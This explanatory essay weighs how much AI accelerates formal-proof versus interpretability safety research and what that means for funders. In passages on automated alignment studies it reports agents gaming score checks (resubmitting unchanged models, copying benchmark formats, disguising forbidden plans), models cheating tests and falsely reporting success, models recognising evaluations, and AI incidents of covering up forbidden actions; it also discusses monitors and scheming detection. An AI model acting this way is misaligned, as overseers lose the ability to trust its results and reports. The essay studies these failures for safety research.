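# Whether AI speeds up formal proof or interpretability research more, and what that means for funding

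## The two kinds of research and what it means to speed them up

AI systems now do part of the work in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI from causing harm. Their help is uneven because most research projects mix tasks that a language model can take over with tasks that still need a person's judgement. Formal verification and interpretability, two kinds of safety research, show this contrast well. Formal verification means proving that a program or system meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. Interpretability means explaining a trained neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.

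Whether AI speeds up formal proof or interpretability research more matters to the foundations, governments and companies that pay for this work. If AI is about to make a task cheap, a grant that pays people to do it by hand may produce little that would not have come soon anyway. People who can do the tasks that stay slow may become more valuable. Because training a researcher takes years, funders have to choose before the evidence is complete.

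Both kinds of research include stages that require different skills. Formal proof research includes writing specifications and writing proofs, and interpretability research includes labelling the parts of a network and working out how those parts interact. AI may speed up these stages by very different amounts.

### How people produce a formal proof

A formal project begins when someone chooses a property worth proving. For software that confines an AI system, the property might be that no program inside a test environment can send data out of it. At this point the property is stated in ordinary language, and choosing it well depends on knowing what could go wrong.

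People then turn the sentence into a specification in the language of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write proofs as code and the computer checks every step. A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_ok (a b : Nat) : a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
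  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first line defines a program, `larger`, that takes two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns the larger one. The line that starts with `theorem` gives the specification, which is that for every a and b, the result is at least a and at least b. The two lines below it are the proof, and they instruct Lean to unfold the definition of `larger`, split the argument into the two cases of the "if", and finish each case with `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic.

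This specification is too weak. A program that returned a + b would also satisfy it, since the sum of two natural numbers is never smaller than either of them. To exclude that program, the author has to add that the result equals a or b. Lean cannot detect the omission, because the theorem is true without that condition.

Larger projects also need a model of the system. A proof is about mathematical objects, so someone has to describe in the proof assistant how the programming language behaves, what the hardware does and what an attacker can do. Even the toy example involves a modelling choice, because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, whereas many programming languages store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. A theorem about natural numbers can fail for these fixed-size numbers.

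The next stage is the proof, which for decades took the most work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives figures for seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had proved correct by 2009. The program had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of the program. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Proof search, which automatically generates candidate proofs until one passes the checker, is meant to reduce this work.

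Running the checker takes computer time and almost no human time. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking, and it is the part of the proof assistant that users have to trust. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the kernel. Its false-accept rate, the share of wrong results that a check lets through, is therefore close to zero for proofs, which is the main reason to expect AI to take over proof writing early. The kernel does not protect against a bad specification, as the a + b program shows.

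After that, the proof needs maintenance. When the program changes, some proofs stop passing and someone has to repair them, which is more proof writing. Someone also has to check whether the old specification still describes what users need, which is part of the specification work.

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification as proofs become automatic, and regards this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann also suggests that AI could help by translating between formal and everyday language, and considers the risk that some meaning might get lost manageable. That view is reasonable for ordinary software, where users mostly know what a program ought to do. It is less reassuring for AI safety, where a property such as "does not deceive its users" has no accepted formal definition.

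### How people explain a network's behaviour

An interpretability project starts from a behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes by the AI company's interpretability team, contains a small and fairly complete example. The team wanted to know why the model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. They collected 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, which is about chance.

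Explanations of a network start from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers first hoped to interpret these neuron by neuron, but single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A simple example from the blog Astral Codex Ten shows why: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Researchers therefore usually study features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for recognisable properties of the input.

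To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This second network splits the activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The rebuilding is imperfect, and whatever the autoencoder loses is missing from every later stage of the analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 using an autoencoder with 16 million features. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

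Feature labelling means writing a short description of what makes a neuron or feature activate. A person or language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and looks for what they have in common. A person or model can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will activate in other text. Labels that look convincing can still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators gave the same direction in a network dramatically different meanings, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passages, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

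To explain how the labelled parts work together, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected network components that carry out an identifiable computation. A common method is to copy activations from one run into another. Given "the capital of France is", a network answers "Paris". Researchers copy one activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into the France run and see whether the answer moves towards "Rome". If it does, the component that produced the activation is a candidate for the circuit.

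Programs can do much of this swapping automatically, but the results only show which components matter. Someone still has to work out what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues describe this step as less formulaic than the others, with researchers relying on intuition to form a hypothesis, designing a custom experiment to test it, and repeating the process until the explanation satisfies them. Published papers rarely show the failed rounds, so it is hard to know how long the step takes.

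In the multiple-choice example, the team traced the wrong answers to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. When the team suppressed only the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, leaving about nine of the 129 questions wrong.

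This is good evidence that the feature matters for these questions, but weaker evidence that the explanation involving attention is complete, because one feature can affect an answer by several routes. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes, is difficult to measure. According to Sharkey and colleagues, scores depend on the details of how the experimenter intervenes, and a circuit that matches the network well on average can match it poorly on individual inputs.

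The last stage is drawing a conclusion about safety. The team asked whether the model was withholding answers strategically, by reasoning in several steps about how to keep them from the user. A developer would also want to know whether the same thing happens in long conversations and whether it calls for a change in training. Someone has to make these judgements, though an experiment on 129 two-option questions can inform them.

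### How each could make AI safer

Formal verification would help mainly with the systems around a trained network. Engineers can prove properties of the software that confines an AI system, checks its permissions or carries its messages, and they can design whole systems with a proof in mind. They can also demand proofs for code that an AI has written. Kleppmann would prefer such verified code to handcrafted code because people wouldn't need to review it. A proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test. Proofs can establish much less about large trained networks themselves.

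Interpretability addresses those networks directly, by detecting and diagnosing bad behaviour. Tests of a model's answers alone may miss a model that deliberately underperforms or tells users what they want to hear. Sharkey and colleagues argue that even shallow, correlational descriptions of a network's internals could help detect such behaviour. For example, a detector that cannot distinguish between a model recognising deception and engaging in it will raise false alarms, but it can still catch deception.

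The need for such detectors has grown because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also describes growing demand for diagnosis after the fact, following incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

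Some of this work needs only part of the sequence from features to circuits. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, to detect when its Mythos model recognised that it was being tested. The probe indicated this between 8% and 17% of the time, and Anthropic then checked how the model behaved with the concept suppressed. Neither step required tracing a full circuit first. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to pursuing uses within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift by their team at Google DeepMind. Any estimate of how much AI speeds up interpretability therefore depends on whether the project aims for a working monitor or a full account of a mechanism.

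### From faster stages to faster research

The speed-up of a piece of research is the time it takes without AI help divided by the time it takes with it. When AI accelerates only some of the stages, the overall figure follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the accelerated stages, and let s be the number of times faster those stages become. The other stages still take a share of 1 − p. The accelerated ones shrink to p/s. The overall speed-up S is therefore:

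S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can get. Suppose that writing proofs takes 80 days of a 100-day formal project, and AI makes it 100 times faster. Those 80 days become 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. Now suppose that labelling and other routine work takes 30 days of a 100-day interpretability project, and AI makes that work 100 times faster. The project still takes 70.3 days, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The 80% and 30% shares are illustrative, not measured.

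| Share of the work that AI accelerates (illustrative) | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous | 100 times faster, and the remaining work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| p = 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Once AI does its share of either project 100 times faster, even a perfect AI would save almost no more time. Doubling the speed of the work left to people would nearly double the speed of the whole project. In the formal project, for example, that work now takes 20 of the 20.8 days. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more extreme case, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total time.

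Research does not follow a strict sequence of stages, and money can move between them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more flexible model in which progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law corresponds to one value of that last quantity. This value seems realistic, since Jones cites estimates across hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the median field is close to it. Those estimates are indirect evidence about AI because they are based on differences between people in research teams, not between machines.

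The flexible model gives somewhat larger gains. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, the simple formula with p = 1/3 gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones obtains 2.25, because the laboratory spends the money it no longer needs for machines on more human work, which adds another factor of 1.5. Human work on the slow stages is then a complement to AI, meaning that it becomes more valuable when AI becomes cheap. The extra gain requires that the additional people can be useful. The research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work and recombine the results. For example, five people can label five batches of features at once, but they may not be able to settle on one specification five times as fast.

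Experiments, as well as people, can limit the pace of research. Jones contrasts fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, with drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort and even a superintelligent AI might speed up progress only modestly. Proof writing resembles pure mathematics. Interpretability is in between, because its experiments run on computers but can be expensive. Each intervention normally requires another run of the network, and researchers need to train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer they want to study.

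AI development itself offers a measured example of people speeding up more than their results. METR, a nonprofit, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But benchmark scores of the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

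In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that the two figures are compatible. Better models come from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms. Finding those algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power too, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. On rough assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work perhaps ten times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself called the staff estimates very weak evidence and warned that its benchmark index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Reports from individual researchers that AI has made them many times faster are therefore a poor guide to p or S, in safety research as in other fields.

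The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking AI output. If checking adds 10 days to each of the illustrative projects, the formal project's speed-up drops from 4.8 to 3.2 and the interpretability project's from 1.4 to 1.2. The kernel checks proofs with almost no human effort. A program can partly check a feature label by comparing the label's predictions with the network's activations. Specifications and accounts of circuits still need a reader who understands the system well enough to notice what is missing.

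## Arguments that work with an automatic check is automated first

An AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times because the proof assistant's kernel rejects failed attempts using very little compute. An explanation of a circuit has no comparable check. This is the main theoretical reason to expect AI to speed up formal proof before interpretability. It is a good reason to expect fast progress in proof writing, but not in the rest of formal verification. Some interpretability work may also turn out to have automatic checks.

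### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is easiest to automate where experiments or formal methods can show whether the work is good. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on that judgement, or try different setups and keep those that work. Otherwise, they may end up with an AI that appeals to their biases or cheats on the test.

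Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a single measure to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. "Normal science" includes biology, physics and mathematics, and people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it through experiments and formal methods. People evaluate "conceptual research", such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, almost entirely by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements can last indefinitely.

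Carlsmith counts both mathematics and circuit analysis as normal science. One example is an Anthropic study that traced how a model worked backwards from a false answer, then tested the explanation by intervening on the features involved. So the argument does not by itself favour proof over interpretability. Carlsmith even considers empirical alignment research better placed than neuroscience, because researchers can access a network's internals directly and run experiments at computer speed.

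The argument implies that AI will automate writing proofs before writing some of the specifications that AI safety would need. Carlsmith classes attempts to formalise ideas such as agency as conceptual research. As with any specification, the kernel cannot check whether such a definition captures what people meant.

Carlsmith is cautious about how much these categories predict. Frontier models were already decent at philosophy when the essay appeared, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. People's good record in normal science also comes from judging other people, whom they could usually trust to be trying to get things right. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to do so.

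### What a check with errors does to a search

The difference between a kernel and an ordinary scientific test becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let q be the share of an AI's candidate results that are correct. Let b be the true-accept rate, the share of correct candidates that a check accepts, and let a be the false-accept rate. Out of N candidates, qN are correct, and the check accepts bqN of them. The remaining (1 − q)N are wrong, and the check accepts a(1 − q)N of those. Among the accepted candidates, the share that are correct is therefore:

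P(correct given accepted) = bq / (bq + a(1 − q))

Suppose only 1 candidate in 100 is correct. If a is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, however many good ones the check wrongly rejects. Now suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.9, which would be respectable for a scientific test. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and the check accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of the 585 accepted candidates, or 15%, are correct.

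Sampling more candidates doesn't raise the share of accepted results that are correct, because the number of candidates cancels out of the formula. A million candidates would produce 58,500 accepted results, 49,500 of them wrong, and someone would have to sort through them.

| Share of candidates that are correct | False-accept rate 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 15% | 4% |
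| 10% | 100% | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

The table gives the share of accepted results that are correct when b is 0.9. A near-perfect check matters most on hard problems, where nearly all attempts fail. When half the attempts succeed, a check that wrongly accepts 5% of bad results is good enough for many purposes. The advantage of proof writing over feature labelling could therefore shrink as models improve and propose fewer wrong labels.

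A second check can also help if it makes different mistakes. The check in the example multiplies the odds that a result is correct by b/a, which is 18. Two such checks with independent errors multiply the odds by 324, and 77% of the results that pass both are correct. But if the second check accepts everything the first one does, the share of passing results that are correct stays at 15%.

### Misleading results without sabotage

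The formula treats the false-accept rate as fixed, but training can raise it. An AI that learns from human approval learns to give both correct answers and the kinds of wrong answers that people approve of. This is one reason Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect that automated research could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

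They call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear, as with deciding what a research paper implies. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Tasks are a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, because extra reviewers then tend to make the same mistake.

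Safety assessments depend on several such tasks. A developer wants to know how likely a new AI system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Releasing the system to find out would be dangerous, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes of its activations. Someone then has to judge how well a probe's reading in a laboratory predicts the system's behaviour after release.

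Someone also has to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the new system is not scheming. Suppose each paper on its own would halve the odds of scheming. Ten independent papers would divide the odds by 1,024. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how language models work, together they may do little more than halve the odds. An assessment that treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper were correct about its own experiment. Such overlap is more likely when many copies of one AI model write the papers, because the copies share the same training and blind spots.

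Reviewers may also not think to check for mistakes that AI systems make but human researchers would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues rely more on reasoning than on measurement, and they do not compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research. Some of their evidence about current models comes from impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks and about wrong safety assessments, which may cause serious harm before anyone can correct them.

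Formal verification still requires some human judgment, because someone has to decide what a theorem implies for the safety of the real system. With a circuit explanation, people have to judge both whether it is right and whether it matters.

### An automatic score for interpretability

Interpretability might get an automatic check of its own. Researchers would measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the network will do, instead of asking whether it looks right.

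In one design, an AI agent develops a method for analysing a network. It can practise on some prediction tasks, but it never sees the tasks that decide its score. The method runs once on the network and stores its results, much as researchers train a sparse autoencoder once and reuse it. A second agent then attempts each hidden task with the stored analysis and again without it. The score, R, is an average over the hidden tasks:

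R = average of R_t(accuracy gained, computation saved)

Here R_t is the reward on task t. One possible task is to estimate how well the network could perform with the best possible prompt. A long search over prompts, which takes a lot of compute, gives a reference answer, and a program can compare the agent's estimate with it. Another task is to predict how widely a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, will work. Perhaps 25 tasks in total would be enough for practice and scoring.

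Savings in computation have to count as well as accuracy because, with enough computing power, the second agent could solve most of these tasks by running the network repeatedly without looking inside it. An analysis of the internals is useful if it gets the same answer with, say, a tenth of the computation. The tasks have to stay hidden because a probe trained for one particular prediction would score well on that prediction but be useless for others. To do well on unfamiliar tasks, a method has to find structure that affects the network's behaviour more generally.

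The design excludes any task on which a language model judges the answers, because an agent trying to raise its score would learn the judge's weaknesses and the false-accept rate would rise. This seriously restricts safety work. To find scheming, researchers would like to search for situations in which a model behaves badly, but recognising bad behaviour in free-form text usually takes a judge. The design also excludes research that aims to turn a vague concern, such as whether an AI will accept correction from people, into something measurable, because nobody can write down a score for it in advance.

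This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability can never have an automatic score, but the score might not work. Clever searches over prompts might beat every method that looks inside the network, or the result might depend heavily on how the designers weigh computation against accuracy. A high-scoring method might also produce an analysis that no person can read. That would be fine for prediction, but Anthropic's team could not have used it to learn why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions. The score could therefore speed up the invention of analysis tools without making circuit explanation much faster.

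*Automation collapse*, a post from the Safety Cases team at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a broader objection to validating automated work only by experiment. Suppose an AI agent invents a way to train safe models, and people test the resulting models without studying the method. To trust the results, they need a reason to believe that their tests would have caught an unsafe model. People have to supply that reason, and it has to cover the agent, the environment it worked in and the tests themselves. This puts them in much the same position as if they had designed the whole procedure and left only the details to AI, which is the "collapse" of the title. The automation may still save a lot of time, but the procedure needs as much scrutiny as one that people wrote.

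People could avoid the collapse by reading and checking the AI's reasoning, but that may be hard and would take much of the time they had hoped to save. Proof checking largely avoids this choice because people only need to justify trusting the kernel, which is one small program, once. That justification then covers every proof the kernel accepts, whoever or whatever wrote it. There is no equivalent justification yet for trusting the interpretability score. Someone would need to explain why an analysis that predicts jailbreaks well should also reveal scheming.

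The objection is weaker against the more routine tasks in either field. *Automation collapse* describes cases where people write the overall procedure and AI fills in the details, such as using language models to explain each neuron or feature, or to formalise a specification at scale. In these cases, people need to be confident that mistakes in the details won't undermine the whole. A commenter under the post also points out that interpretability explains existing models, so an argument about ways of training safe models does not fit it exactly.

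### A test on ten measurable failures

The experiment closest to these arguments was about training methods rather than proofs or explanations of networks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce bad behaviour in small language models. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure that benchmarks can measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and revealing private information.

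For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score from a separate program. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The program combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one result did not improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

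The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is strong evidence that AI agents can already do useful safety research when they get a score from a reasonable metric after every attempt.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. In the headline comparison, on deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. These figures are not directly comparable. The 85% averages the best results from several runs, each with many attempts (over 150 in the main run). The 20% is the average of single proposals by six people, who could not see a score and revise.

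That difference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose people and AI had equally good ideas, with results spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A single idea would score 50% on average, while the best of 150 would score about 99%.

Comparing the best ideas on each side is fairer, although the AI still had far more attempts. On deception, the two highest human results that Chen and colleagues mark are 51% and 68%, while the best AI method in the main run reached 82%. The AI's best method also won on the other six failures for which people submitted ideas. The AI took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human ideas. But on three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the AI took 8.6 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

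The study also shows that a method can score well on one benchmark without solving the underlying problem. In a separate run, agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second.

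Using several benchmarks helped, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran automated conversations that tried to draw out deception and rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method only to 5.7. Results on prompt injection were similar. They tested only four methods for each failure, so it is uncertain whether higher benchmark scores stop mattering above the middle of the ranking.

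An earlier Anthropic project, on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, points to the same difficulty. Two researchers recovered 23% of the available performance gap in seven days. Claude agents then continued the work for five more days and brought the total to 97%, for about $18,000. According to a headline in The Decoder, the results later vanished in production.

Agents can also exploit the check deliberately. A monitor that itself ran on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied the benchmarks' format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan.

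Resubmitting a wrong result can get it past a noisy check. If the result has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Submitting a wrong proof to the kernel 20 times gains nothing. In Chen and colleagues' study, only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but says this may not hold for future models.

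### The same model on questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in another study from August 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a scale of 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

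The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature with little human help. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible. But the agents failed at deciding what the results meant and what to try next.

One of the questions, which is close to interpretability, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tested several signals from the model's internals and gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Circuit analysis also involves forming a hypothesis, seeing it fail and thinking of a better one, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as its least formulaic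 part.

A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so these results don't show whether it would have accepted a good one. A low false-accept rate isn't enough to show that the reviewer is useful, because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

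Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result describes what agents could do in mid-2026.

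The contrast with Anthropic's study is informative because the same model did the work in both, but the comparison is not controlled. The agents that worked on deception had more than 150 attempts and needed only one good result, while each agent in the other study had to produce a single paper, on a question that may have been harder.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient, because success there is easy to verify. They leave open how much of AI progress depends on open-ended work. In interpretability, that probably varies by project. A team building a deception monitor can score each version on held-out examples if it has ones it trusts, and agents could then improve the monitor much as they improved the training methods. Explaining an unfamiliar mechanism is more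 like the tasks the agents failed at.

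## What can be proved about trained networks

Making proofs easier to produce helps AI safety only where there are theorems worth proving. These might be about the ordinary software around an AI system, a larger system that engineers have designed with a safety proof in mind, or the trained network itself.

The software is the easiest part to prove theorems about because people wrote it in a language with exact rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a theorem that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Such a theorem holds whatever an AI system tries, so nobody has to understand the network to prove it. But it covers only what the formal model of the machine includes, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. It also doesn't limit what an AI system does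 with access it is supposed to have.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the outside world. In their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which changes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

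Suppose an AI system proposes settings for an electricity grid. The world model describes how power flows through the grid, the specification sets a maximum load for every line, and the verifier blocks any setting it can't show to be safe. The verifier's guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Nobody needs to know how the AI chose the settings, so this approach could succeed without progress in interpretability.

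The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, that is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so even a flawless proof gives little assurance over long periods unless the world model is extremely accurate.

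In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models for the threats that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

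*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, engineers may be able to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if they can't predict it. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover.

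The two sides disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do requires simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The other side replies that a DNA synthesis machine doesn't need such a prediction, because it could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and refuse to make anything that might enter a cell. This would block some useful gene therapies. It is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, but it is still very hard because it requires a complete list of the surface proteins and a reliable model of how they bind. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls such proposals wildly beyond the state of the art in biology.

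Specifications of harm are harder to defend. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so even "misinformation" has no obvious formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is vague and that a simple proxy for it may fail once an AI optimises against that proxy. They suggest writing narrower specifications for particular uses and having AI assistants look for cases a draft specification gets wrong. The later defence concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

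That concession matters because the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone could write a specification against exploiting human psychology. The defence's partial answer is to accept an AI's solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it almost no room to hide a message. But the critic also asks how much economically valuable work has provably unique solutions, and the answer may be very little.

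Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising in closed, well-understood settings, such as a grid. Building the world model and writing the specification are its slow stages, so automatic proof writing alone would not make it practical. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme based on these ideas, has already changed its plans because of AI progress. It stopped investing in specialised AI systems and turned to tools that general-purpose AI could use for this work, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It moved £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models, as the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains, and has since shifted its applications work towards cybersecurity.

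### Checking every input

The simplest proof of a trained network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a very small task. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each number has 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

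A fifth token would raise the total to over a billion. With a vocabulary of 50,000, which is realistic for a language model, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just 10 tokens, too many for any computer to check. Testing a random sample gives a good estimate of average accuracy but can easily miss a rare and dangerous failure.

Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs of statements of this form:

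true accuracy ≥ b

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, a certain program never returns a number above the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights gives the lower bound b. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, b may be too low to be useful, but it can't exceed the true accuracy.

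### How understanding shortens a proof

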